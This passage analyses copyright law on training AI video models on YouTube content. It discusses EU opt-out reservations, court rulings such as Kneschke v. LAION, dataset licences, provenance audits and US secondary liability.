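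LAION won under the research exception. The court accepted that building a dataset can be research even if it yields no new knowledge itself, because researchers can use the dataset to gain knowledge later. LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies also trained on it. Kneschke alleged that a company had influence over LAION but couldn't show that the company had preferential access to the results.

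The judges did not decide whether Article 4 applied, but they doubted that it would have helped LAION, because the agency's ban on bots was probably a valid reservation. They thought a ban in ordinary language can be machine-readable if software available at the time can understand it. They found it contradictory to let companies use the exception to build ever better language models without expecting them to use such models to read the reservations.

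On 10 December 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal. According to its announcement, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court held that the research exception covered the download and that Article 4 did too. It agreed that the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own, since he used the agency to market the pictures, but held that it was not machine-readable. According to *LAION Round 2* (2025), by the European digital policy group Open Future, the court required that software be able to interpret the reservation well enough to leave the work out automatically, not just capture its text. The agency's terms did not mention mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the ban on bots included it. *Germany*, by the law firm ECIJA, explains that the owner has to prove that software could have interpreted the reservation this way at the time of the copying.

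The court judged the technology of late 2021, before large language models were widely available. Open Future doubts that the same terms would fail the test for copying in 2025, and that seems right, since a language model can now easily read a paragraph of legal terms. The ruling is a better guide for research groups than for companies. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may keep one, both or neither of the ruling's grounds.

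### *Like Company v. Google*

The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI training. Its first generative AI case began when Like Company, a Hungarian company that runs news sites, objected to Google's Gemini chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, the summary included the dimensions of a pool the article had never mentioned. Like Company relies on a special right of press publishers over online uses of their publications, not on copyright.

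A court in Budapest sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training. Advocate General Szpunar gave an opinion on 3 November 2026, which the judges may follow, and often do, but don't have to. Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles in the case, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication anyway. Szpunar still addressed the issue for completeness and concluded that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges have begun deliberating.

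The opinion is the most authoritative statement so far that Article 4 covers training, and it favours companies. But some of its views on the hypothetical questions are explicitly provisional. If the judges take the advice to leave those questions alone, the case will end without a binding answer on training.

In November 2025 the regional court in Munich took a narrower view, ruling against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. Simple requests had led ChatGPT to reproduce song lyrics, and the court concluded that the model itself contained copies of them. It held that the mining exception covers copies a company makes while preparing training data, but not copies stored in a model through training. OpenAI's appeal is before the higher court in Munich. Under the regional court's reasoning, a golf teacher who could get a video generator to reproduce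 their lesson would have a claim even if they had not reserved any rights.

### Can a YouTube creator reserve rights?

A photographer with a website can put a machine-readable reservation in its robots.txt file, the most common place for one. The golf teacher can't do this on YouTube, because YouTube controls the file for the whole site.

The Hamburg rulings help the teacher with one part of this problem, because both courts attributed a platform's reservation to the person whose work it marketed. Like YouTube, the stock agency had a non-exclusive licence that it could pass on to others. But the agency decided which customers could use the photograph and for what, whereas YouTube asks creators whether other companies may train on their videos. Still, creators who publish through YouTube depend on it to control access to the files, and it would be odd if they could not benefit from a ban that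 YouTube imposes on everyone who visits the site and that protects their videos.

It is less certain that YouTube's terms reserve the right to mine. They ban downloading and scraping, which is not quite an express reservation, and the Hamburg appeal court counted similar vagueness against the stock agency. Courts elsewhere have differed on the form a reservation must take. According to Open Future, an Amsterdam court ruled in 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban in a policy published as an ordinary web page. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar takes the middle position that a website's terms can be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret them. Under that test, YouTube's terms probably reserve rights against a company that downloads videos today, but probably did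 not in 2021, when Xue and colleagues published their paper on HD-VILA-100M.

YouTube's setting for third-party training may be better evidence, because it is off by default and software can read it through the Data API. A company could object that a creator who never changed the setting has not "expressly" reserved anything. The company could also point out that the setting records a permission under YouTube's contract, not a reservation under copyright law. A creator who deliberately left the setting off would have a stronger answer than one who had never seen it, but the API would show the same status for both.

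Creators can also write a reservation into each video's description, for example that they reserve all rights to text and data mining under Article 4 of the directive. The reservation is in ordinary language, but it names the use and is attached to the video. Some dataset builders already feed descriptions to software, as Chen and colleagues did for Panda-70M, and a company that did the same in Europe could hardly claim that it couldn't read them. However, no court appears to have ruled on a reservation in a video description, and it wouldn't protect copies that strangers upload without it.

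A reservation does not affect copying that has already happened. It also does not affect research organisations, because owners cannot opt out of Article 3, as heise online's *AI Training* notes in its report on the Hamburg appeal.

### Is a download that breaks the terms lawful access?

Both exceptions require lawful access, so a dataset builder without it needs permission even if the creator never objected. Under the directive's recitals, content that is freely available online counts as lawfully accessible. In *Kneschke*, the regional court found that LAION had lawful access to the watermarked preview, although the agency's terms banned bots. Kneschke had not disputed this, which weakens the finding, but the reasoning is sound. If breaking a website's terms always made access unlawful, a platform could use its terms to block research mining, which the directive doesn't allow contracts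 to do. For companies, the more useful question is whether the terms are a valid reservation of rights.

Technical barriers are a bigger problem. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar believes that a company training a model may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. The US bans bypassing access controls, while the EU's 2001 copyright directive bans bypassing effective measures against either access or copying. A company therefore gains much less in the EU by arguing that YouTube's cipher is only a copy control. In 2023 the regional court in Hamburg treated the cipher as an effective measure in record companies' suit against the firm hosting youtube-dl's website.

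EU law doesn't entitle research organisations to break technical protection either. It expects rights holders to give researchers a way to use the exception where protection blocks it, and member states must step in if they don't. LAION's victory over Kneschke therefore doesn't settle whether LAION-BVD is lawful. LAION fetched Kneschke's photograph from an open web page, but it used yt-dlp to collect the videos.

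LAION also shares those videos with research institutions, which goes beyond copying. German law allows researchers to share mined material only with a limited group for joint research, or with individuals who check the quality of the research. LAION offers the videos to any institution that accepts the terms, which seems broader than the law allows.

### Do dataset builders notice when owners object?

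The most detailed evidence concerns images, not video. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion links to images with captions. It checked samples for signs that owners had restricted use, such as copyright notices, watermarks, website terms and robots.txt files.

In one study of an image dataset, researchers examined the fifty web domains that supplied the most images, which accounted for about 45% of the English-captioned images they could still download from a smaller sample. Of the images from those domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping. Copyright notices appeared in about 2.5% of the English-captioned images, which the researchers scaled up to roughly 122 million in the full dataset. They also checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106. The four automatic detectors they tried on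 the same images either missed many watermarks or raised many false alarms.

The robots.txt results show how easily a builder can miss an objection. Among images from sites whose file named GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that blocked it completely. Among images from sites whose file had a rule for all robots, only 3.9% came from sites that blocked every robot completely. Many site owners evidently want to keep AI companies away but still appear in search engines. The GPTBot blocks have no effect on someone who downloads the images with a general-purpose tool, because the tool does not use that name.

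Not all of these signals are reservations under EU law. A copyright notice identifies a picture's owner but does not state whether software may analyse it, and the team set out to study consent in the United States. The audit does show that owners object through many channels that overlap very little, and that the people who assembled CommonPool did not filter for most of them. An audit of a YouTube dataset could show that YouTube objects to scraping, but it would reveal much less about individual creators, because nearly every video is subject to the same terms and the same robots.txt file.

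### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4 with state-of-the-art technology. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count models that generate video from text as general-purpose if their training used more than 10^23 computing operations. Both duties apply to providers of open-source models, but not to groups that only publish datasets.

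Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't let the golf teacher claim damages, so a teacher who wants money still has to sue for copyright infringement.

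Lawmakers wanted these duties to cover companies that train outside Europe. A recital in the Act states that anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU should respect reservations wherever the model was trained. The binding text requires only a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't normally govern copying in California, so a company that trains there could argue that it has nothing to comply with. The Commission could reply that this reading would defeat the purpose of the duty, since most large models come from outside the EU.

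A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details of the EU AI Act's copyright rules. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise not to bypass technical protection when they crawl the web, to avoid known piracy sites, to follow robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable signals, to reduce the risk of infringing output, and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. For video, the promise not to bypass technical protection may matter more than the promise to follow robots.txt, because companies would have trouble downloading from YouTube at all without bypassing its protection.

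The summary follows a template that the Commission issued in the same month. Providers name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content. A golf teacher could learn from the summary that a company had used Panda-70M, then look for the lesson in that dataset's published list. If the company had scraped YouTube itself, the summary might show only the domain name, and the teacher couldn't tell from it whether the lesson was included.

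Companies also need to know which signals to obey. In late 2025 the Commission consulted on a list of accepted protocols, while several systems were competing for adoption and an internet standards group was struggling to agree on basic terms such as "search". By November 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft planned to honour a common robots.txt signal against training, according to Cornelißen. That will help people who run their own websites. A YouTube creator would benefit only if YouTube adopted the signal for the whole site or let each channel send it.

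### The UK, Japan, Singapore and India

Other countries have different rules on when permission is needed. In the policy brief *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off, since easier access to training data leaves its owners worse off. Biga prefers the EU's opt-out to requiring a licence for every work, and argues that copyright still protects creators against what a trained model produces. That protection does little for a creator who objects to the training itself. Meta, which has an obvious interest in the rules, funded the brief.

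The UK allows copying for data analysis without permission only for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access, and contracts can't override that exception. A company that copies the golf lesson in London to train a commercial model therefore needs permission. In 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, like the EU's, and creators objected fiercely. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer preferred that option, but it didn't choose another, so the law hasn't changed. The law applies only to copying done in the UK. Getty Images, which sued Stability AI over an image generator, dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy.

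Japan is much more permissive. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has allowed people to use works, even commercially, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the works express. Machine analysis normally meets that condition, and creators have no formal opt-out. The exception doesn't cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Government guidance from 2024 suggests that it may also not apply when a developer trains a model to reproduce particular creators' expression. A company that trained a general video generator on the golf lesson would probably be safe, but one that tuned a model to imitate this teacher's videos would be taking a risk.

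Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act allows copying for computational data analysis, including for commercial purposes, and voids contract terms that exclude or restrict it. YouTube's ban on downloading would therefore probably not help the teacher there. The user must still have lawful access, and getting around a paywall is one of the Act's examples of unlawful access. Access that breaches a database's terms is also unlawful, unless the Act voids those terms. A ban on copying for analysis is clearly void, but a general ban on bots is harder to classify because it restricts much more than analysis. The user may share the copies only to verify results or for joint research.

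India is considering a system in which creators could not refuse but would be paid. Under a government committee's December 2025 proposal, which is not law, AI developers would automatically get a licence to train on any work they have lawfully accessed. Once they earned money from their models, they would pay royalties at rates set by a government-appointed committee. A single body would collect the money and distribute it to creators who had registered their works. The golf teacher would not need to find out who had copied the lesson or prove any harm. It is unclear how much one video would earn, and most channels may receive very little.

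The table assumes that the copying takes place in the country named.

| Place | Research use | Commercial use | Who must act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed for research organisations with lawful access | Allowed with lawful access, unless the owner has reserved rights | For commercial use, the creator, by objecting; for research, nobody |
| UK | Allowed if non-commercial and with lawful access | Permission needed | For commercial use, the company, by asking |
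| Japan | Allowed if the purpose is not to enjoy the work, within limits | Same rule | Nobody; the creator can only argue later that the exception doesn't apply |
| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access | Same rule | Nobody; a contract can't forbid it |
| India (proposal) | Automatic licence | Automatic licence, with royalties on revenue | The creator, by registering to be paid |

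## What rights does a dataset's licence give?

A published dataset that includes the golf lesson will often come with its own licence, sometimes one that allows commercial use. That licence gives a company no rights in the lesson, because the dataset's publisher cannot license a video that belongs to the teacher. In a US infringement case, a company that honestly relied on the licence might pay lower damages, but it would still need a defence such as fair use.

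Dataset builders own fairly little of what they publish. They may own their software, captions that people wrote for them, and perhaps their selection and arrangement of the clips. Web addresses and timestamps are facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Model-written captions probably have no US copyright, since a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work must have a human author. Builders in the EU may also have a database right if they invested substantially in collecting the material.

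### What the licence texts cover

Snap offers Panda-70M "for non-commercial, research purposes only", and its notice defines research as "study, instruction, or non-commercial research, testing or validation". Snap also disclaims any warranty of title or non-infringement, so it doesn't promise that it owns the material or that using it is lawful. Chen and colleagues tell users to follow the licence of HD-VILA-100M, the Microsoft dataset the videos came from. But Microsoft's researchers didn't own the videos either, so neither licence gives users the creators' permission.

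The record of where a dataset's videos came from may also be incomplete. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Snap counts eight videos from the channel MrShortGame Golf in Panda-70M but only two in HD-VILA-100M. If Panda-70M came entirely from HD-VILA-100M, HD-VILA-100M should contain all eight.

Microsoft Research says it released HD-VILA-100M publicly in March 2022, and The Next Web (2026) describes the dataset as published for academic purposes. Copies on Hugging Face carry other licence labels. TempoFunk's copy is marked AGPL-3.0, a software licence that allows commercial use if users share their changes. Another, teowu's *hd-vila-meta*, is marked Apache-2.0, which allows nearly any use. Uploaders can't loosen Microsoft's terms by picking a different label, and none of these labels affects the video creators' rights.

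Google has offered YouTube-8M since 2016 under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which allows commercial use. The dataset has labels and numerical summaries computed from the picture and sound of about eight million videos, but no footage. The licence therefore covers Google's computations, and anyone who wants to train on the videos themselves has to get them elsewhere. Miech and colleagues' project page for HowTo100M has a warning about bias in the data but apparently no licence terms. If a dataset has no licence, its builders haven't given permission to use even the parts they own.

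Other dataset builders have been more direct about what they don't own. WebVid, from the University of Oxford, listed about 10.7 million captioned stock clips. Its terms on GitHub state, "We do not own the copyright to any of the collected data", and rely on the UK exception for non-commercial research. The team withdrew the dataset in early 2024 after a legal demand from Shutterstock, the agency that sold the clips. *nxml-pokemon-legends-za — Non-Commercial Research License v1.0* (Saben, 2026) licenses recordings of a player's controller movements and expressly excludes the accompanying game footage. This last approach is the clearest, because users can see which permission is missing.

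### What "research only" means in practice

Snap granted Panda-70M's licence, so it can enforce the research-only clause. If a company used the dataset commercially, Snap could claim copyright infringement for any part that copyright protects. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a software developer who ignored the conditions of a free licence could be liable for infringement, not just breach of contract. Snap could also sue for breach of contract if the company had agreed to the terms. Terms that users must accept before downloading are easier to enforce than a notice at the bottom of a web page.

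The damages would probably be modest because Snap gives the list away, although it could cite the commercial licences it offers by separate agreement. No builder of a video dataset appears to have sued a company over such a clause, probably in part because a lawsuit would raise questions about how the builder obtained the videos.

The golf teacher is in a weaker position because they aren't a party to the dataset licence. The clause seems designed to protect the builder by limiting the project to research, and that purpose counts against the teacher under California's test for outsiders who want to enforce a contract.

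Some terms come closer to protecting creators. One video dataset on Hugging Face requires users to acknowledge that the videos belong to their owners, who can ask for their removal. AI2, a non-profit research institute, has asked users of a collection from YouTube and Google Images to agree to obey takedown requests. A creator whose request was ignored could argue that the user made this promise for creators' benefit. This argument would be stronger than any based on a research-only clause, but no court appears to have tested it.

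Ignoring a research-only clause can still hurt a company in a creator's lawsuit. Ted Entertainment alleges that Snap used academic datasets to build commercial products, but it is suing under Section 1201, not the dataset licences. The alleged use would be evidence of commercial purpose, which matters to fair use in an infringement case. It could also show that the company knew the material was restricted, making it harder to claim that it had no reason to suspect a violation.

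The complaint goes too far in alleging that some of the licences prohibited any use that would involve downloading the underlying videos. Such a ban would make little sense for a list of addresses and timestamps, and Snap's licence for Panda-70M doesn't contain one.

### Do academic datasets launder data for companies?

Critics say that companies use academic datasets to distance themselves from the copying. Baio (2022), in *AI Data Laundering*, argued that leaving data collection and training to non-commercial groups "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". That year, for example, Meta trained its video generator Make-A-Video on WebVid and part of HD-VILA-100M. Oxford, which compiled WebVid, relied on an exception for non-commercial research, but that didn't authorise Meta's copying.

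Courts generally assess each person's copying separately. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a US appeals court considered a copy shop that sold packs of course readings to students without paying publishers. The shop pointed to the students' educational purpose, but the court held that the shop's own commercial copying was not fair use. A company that trains a product on videos a university collected would face the same difficulty if it relied on the university's purpose.

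The EU's research exception also doesn't transfer from one user to another, so a company that later copies the same videos for a product needs its own legal basis. Lewis Silkin's *How to opt out your images from use in AI training* notes that the Hamburg court ruled only on LAION's creation of its image dataset, not on AI developers' later use of it. LAION's win therefore doesn't show that Stability AI acted lawfully when it trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on part of that dataset.

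The charge is stronger when a university does the training and a company takes over the finished model. The company might never copy a video, so the creator would have to argue that the model contains a copy, which the Munich court accepted for song lyrics. Datasets also make it harder to find out which companies used a video.

Calling a dataset "academic" can also be misleading. Piracy Monitor's *YouTube publisher sues Amazon, Apple, OpenAI for allegedly using their videos* notes that the suits against those three companies concern datasets that other people compiled for academic research. Snap, however, helped to build Panda-70M, whose research-only clause restricts other users but not Snap.

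Hochlehnert and colleagues release LAION-BVD "exclusively for research purposes and NOT for commercial use". They encourage users to follow platform terms, though YouTube's terms ban the kind of downloading that produced the dataset. According to LAION's *Access BVD-RAW*, researchers must describe their project and institution to get the video files. A service called GRASS then copies the files to their storage and may charge up to $2.50 per terabyte. GRASS comes from Wynd Labs, which pays people to share their home internet connections. One of the paper's authors works there.

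None of this shows that Wynd Labs trains models on the videos or gets better access than researchers do. But Kneschke lost partly because he couldn't show that a company had preferential access to LAION's results, so a creator suing over LAION-BVD would ask about GRASS.

### How often licences and sources disagree

The Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, conducted the broadest audit of these labels. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 to their original sources by hand and compared each dataset's licence with the sources' terms. The 104 video datasets total 1.13 million hours, and 71% of the video data came from YouTube.

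The table breaks down the video hours. A source counts as restricted if it forbids commercial use, crawling, AI development, or use in general.

| Dataset's own licence | Share of all video hours | Share of all video hours with this licence and restricted sources |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 33.8% | 33.7% |
| Commercial use allowed | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Not specified | 44.1% | 43.9% |
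| Total | 100% | 99.1% |

Only 0.6% of the hours were open to commercial use under both the dataset's licence and the sources' terms. A developer who kept only commercially licensed datasets would have 22.1% of the hours, but nearly all of those would come from restricted sources.

Longpre and colleagues give two figures for the mismatch between licences and sources. The 65% in their main text includes datasets with restricted sources and no clear licence. The 21.6% in their appendix counts only direct contradictions, such as a licence that allows commercial use of material whose source forbids it. The lower figure is a better measure of misleading labels, because a dataset without a clear licence has no label permitting commercial use.

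The 99.1% figure also reflects YouTube's rules more than creators' wishes. The audit labels each dataset by its strictest source, and YouTube forbids crawling, so a dataset drawn from YouTube counts as restricted even if every creator in it would agree to training. The restricted share is 70.2% when counted by dataset instead of by hour, so the unrestricted datasets are mostly small.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), the Initiative's first audit, covered text datasets. It reports that 66% of the Hugging Face licence labels it analysed fell into a different category of use from the one the dataset's author had chosen. The Hugging Face label was often more permissive.

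Two newer audits by researchers at Queen's University in Canada followed datasets into models and then into applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked for the documents that permissive licences require people to pass on. Of the datasets with permissive labels, 96.5% lacked the licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. The team warns that users could therefore lack valid permission. That may be too pessimistic, since a court could well treat a clear label from the owner as permission even if the licence text is missing.

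Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 paths from a dataset through a model to an application in *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026). On 62.3% of the paths, at least one step had no declared licence. Where all three steps had one, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, but the terms of each type of licence with stronger conditions reached it less than 7% of the time. For example, the licence for the dataset wukong100m forbids commercial use, but none of the 89 models trained on it has that restriction.

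These figures describe labels and don't prove that anyone broke the law. It is unsettled whether a dataset's licence governs a model trained on it, so a developer who drops the label may not be breaching a legal duty. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have declared training data, so the audit leaves out most of them. Still, a creator or dataset builder can't expect a "non-commercial" label to reach the people who use the final product.

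### Datasets of Creative Commons videos

Some dataset builders avoid the ownership problem by using only videos that creators have published under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, one of the options YouTube offers. The permission then normally comes from the creator.

In 2024 the French company Pleias released YouTube-Commons, which contains transcripts, but not footage, of about 3.2 million videos from some 721,000 channels. Hugging Face drew on it later that year to make FineVideo, which contains 43,751 video files totalling about 3,400 hours. *VideoUFO* (2025) describes a set of about 1.09 million short clips, which its makers found by searching YouTube for Creative Commons videos. Older collections draw on Vimeo, including one that the US standards agency NIST has distributed for testing video search. Users must sign NIST's *Data Agreement* to get access, although the videos already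 carry public licences.

FineVideo has less than 1% of the hours in HD-VILA-100M. Openly licensed images are scarce too. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01% of the images in LAION-5B were clearly licensed for unrestricted use, and that keeping only those images severely skewed the dataset. Training a model only on Creative Commons videos could also skew its data, because people who choose that licence may not film the same things as everyone else.

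The licence requires credit. YouTube-Commons lists each video's title, link, channel and upload date, which is probably enough for the dataset itself. The duty to give credit applies to people who share the work or an adaptation of it, so a company that trains a model may not have to credit anyone if the model contains no copy and isn't an adaptation. If a court finds that the model does contain a copy or is an adaptation, a company that credits nobody could lose the licence and need another defence.

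A creator who regrets choosing a Creative Commons licence can change the setting on YouTube, but can't withdraw the licence from people who already have the work. Hugging Face lets creators ask for their videos to be removed from FineVideo, though the licence doesn't require it to.

Some of these licences may come from strangers who re-uploaded the video, in which case YouTube-Commons would also credit the wrong person. YouTube reduces the risk by refusing the Creative Commons option for videos with a Content ID claim, but most individual creators don't have access to Content ID. Volunteers at Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, check individual YouTube uploads for false licences, but a team with three million videos can't do the same by hand.

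Even when a video's owner chose its Creative Commons licence, people disagree about whether that was consent to training. The legal argument for consent is strong. The owner had to select the licence, because YouTube applies its own standard licence by default, and Creative Commons licences allow copying and adaptation even in media not yet invented. A golf teacher who chose one in 2014 would find it hard to argue that it didn't cover machine learning.

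But the teacher may only have meant to let other golf clubs reuse the lesson. IBM ran into this problem in 2019, when it released about a million face photographs taken from Creative Commons pictures on Flickr, to help make facial recognition less biased. Some photographers objected after journalists told them, as did some of the people in the pictures, who had not chosen a licence. Creative Commons responded that its licences deal with copyright and are not a good tool for protecting privacy or settling research ethics.

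A YouTube video can now have a Creative Commons licence while its channel's setting for third-party training is off. The licence probably settles the copyright question in favour of a company training on the video, but it doesn't lift YouTube's ban on scraping, which, as Longpre and colleagues note, applies even to videos with permissive licences. Both settings are visible through YouTube's Data API, so a dataset builder could leave out every video on which they conflict.

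## Does publishing links instead of videos lower the risk?

Publishing links lowers the publisher's risk because they don't distribute the footage. It doesn't lower the risk for a company that downloads the videos from those links, because that company makes a new copy of each one and needs its own justification. Creators benefit a little, since a link stops working when they take the video down and a public list lets them check whether their videos are on it.

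Publishing only links protects the publisher less than it seems to, because dataset builders have usually downloaded the videos already. Snap's researchers, for example, needed the footage to run captioning models on Panda-70M's clips. That copying needs a legal defence whatever they publish afterwards, and the photographer in *Kneschke v. LAION* sued over this step. Compiling links without downloading the videos is safer. Hochlehnert and colleagues published 1.3 billion links in LAION-BVD but tried to download only about 130 million videos, so they seem not to have copied the videos behind roughly nine in ten links.

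### What each kind of release contains

Video datasets reach the public in four main forms.

| Release | Example | Does the publisher hand out the creator's work? | Does the user download from YouTube? | If the creator deletes the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video files | FineVideo | Yes | No | Existing files keep circulating |
| Links with timestamps | Panda-70M | No | Yes | New users can't get it |
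| Numerical features | YouTube-8M | Probably not, if nobody can rebuild the video from them | No | Features remain |
| Captions alone | Transcripts in YouTube-Commons | Yes for the speaker's words; usually not for a model's description | No | Captions remain |

Features are numbers that a model computes from a video. For each second of footage, YouTube-8M has about a thousand one-byte numbers describing the picture and 128 describing the sound. US law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive the work, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Nobody could rebuild a watchable video from so few numbers, so they probably aren't a copy. They are enough to train a program that labels videos, but not a video generator.

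Other numbers preserve much more of the original video. Many video generators train on compressed encodings of clips, which a matching decoder can turn back into nearly the same footage. Publishing these encodings would in effect be publishing the videos.

The legal risk of publishing captions also varies. "A man in a blue shirt hits a ball out of a bunker" states a fact about the lesson, and copyright doesn't protect facts. Subtitles are riskier because they reproduce what the teacher said, and a scripted lesson is a written work as well as a film. Very detailed descriptions of fiction can also infringe. In *Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993), an appeals court in New York ruled against the publisher of a book that retold the plots of a television series at length. Models now write captions several paragraphs long, so a dataset that described every scene of a drama could come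 close to infringing, though one that described golf lessons probably wouldn't.

### Does a link count as a use in US law?

US copyright owners control both the copying and the public display of their works. Courts in different parts of the country disagree on whether pointing to a work counts as displaying it.

In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued Google over its image search. Google stored small versions of the photographs on its own servers, but the full-size versions stayed on other people's websites and appeared in a frame on Google's page. The federal appeals court in California held that Google displayed only the small versions, which was fair use. For the full-size versions, Google had only sent the user's browser an address. Lawyers call this the server test because it depends on whose server holds the file. The same court applied it in *Hunley v.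 Instagram* (2023), where photographers complained that news sites had embedded their Instagram posts. The sites stored no copies, so they hadn't infringed, and Instagram couldn't be liable for helping them.

Several trial judges in New York have rejected the test. They reason that the Copyright Act defines display as showing a copy, and that someone can show a copy without possessing it.

In April 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, left the server test undecided in *Richardson v. Townsquare Media, Inc*, an opinion reproduced on FindLaw. Delray Richardson, a videographer, had sued Townsquare, which owns the hip-hop news site XXL. XXL had embedded an X post containing Richardson's 42-second video of Michael Jordan breaking up a fight, and a YouTube video of an interview with the rapper Melle Mel. It had also used stills from both as headline images. Townsquare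 chose not to argue that embedding falls outside copyright, so the judges assumed that it falls inside. Proskauer, a law firm, writes that the court declined to adopt the test, which is true but easy to misread as a rejection. The law professor Eric Goldman describes the outcome more exactly in *We Still Don’t Know the Second Circuit’s Position on Embedding*.

A link-only dataset should be safe from a display claim on either view. An embedded video plays on the page, whereas a row in Panda-70M is text, and the reader sees no video until they go to YouTube. The *Richardson* judges seem to have had this difference in mind when they suggested, among other alternatives to embedding the whole Jordan video, that XXL could have included "a hyperlink to the post, forgoing any reproduction of the video". They weren't deciding whether links infringe, but their suggestion would be hard to reconcile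 with a rule that links do.

Townsquare won on the Melle Mel video because the court found that YouTube's terms unambiguously make uploaders license other users to embed their videos. A dataset's project page can therefore play sample clips through YouTube's player, as long as the uploader had the right to grant that licence. Richardson never disputed that the channel had that right, but a golf teacher whose lesson a stranger had re-uploaded could.

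YouTube's licence doesn't cover saving the clips, and other platforms may not even allow embedding. Proskauer quotes a 2025 New York ruling that X's terms license users' posts to X but not to websites that embed them.

Richardson also argued that XXL had broken other YouTube rules, including one that limits viewing to personal, non-commercial use. The judges treated these rules as promises between Townsquare and YouTube that only YouTube could enforce, because the licence was not conditional on following them. This reasoning makes it harder for creators to enforce YouTube's ban on scraping, but they can still sue for infringement over copying that the licence never covered.

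The appeals court reached the opposite result on the stills. The trial judge had thought a single frame was too small a part of a video to matter, but the appeals court disagreed because readers could easily recognise the videos and because the Copyright Act specifically mentions the individual images of a film. It sent the claim back without deciding whether the stills were fair use. A dataset builder who adds a thumbnail to each link is copying and publishing part of the video, and would need a defence like Google's in *Perfect 10*.

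### Is the publisher responsible for what users do?

Anyone who wants to train on Panda-70M has to download the videos, and Snap knows this. A creator might therefore argue that Snap, as the publisher, is liable for helping users infringe copyright, which is called secondary liability. A US Supreme Court decision has made secondary liability much harder to establish.

Sony and other music owners won a $1 billion jury award against Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. A firm working for the owners had sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement on subscribers' connections in about two years. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner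 can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough.

Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the decision seems to do away with an older test under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. Under the version of that test used in *Perfect 10*, a search engine could be liable if it knew of specific infringing pictures and didn't take simple steps against them. Under the old approach, the golf teacher could have written to a dataset's publisher, named the rows containing stolen copies of the lesson, and sued if the publisher did nothing. Such a letter would now do much less to support a lawsuit.

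Publishing links may still carry some risk. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer's case against Twitter, now X, in which a California judge let all the copyright claims continue six days after *Cox*. The photographer said that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices, and the judge contrasted this with Cox's efforts to discourage infringement. But Twitter hosted the photographs itself, while the publisher of a link list has no video to take down.

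Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two routes. Sotomayor would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, where a court can infer intent if someone knows that their act is substantially certain to lead to the wrong. Dataset publishers would be more exposed than Cox under that test, because nearly everyone who trains on Panda-70M has to copy the videos, while most people who buy internet access don't use it to infringe.

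### Why a download script makes a difference

A publisher who supplies a program for downloading the videos does more than link to them. The best guide to the legal consequences is *Nazemian v. Nvidia*, a case about books.

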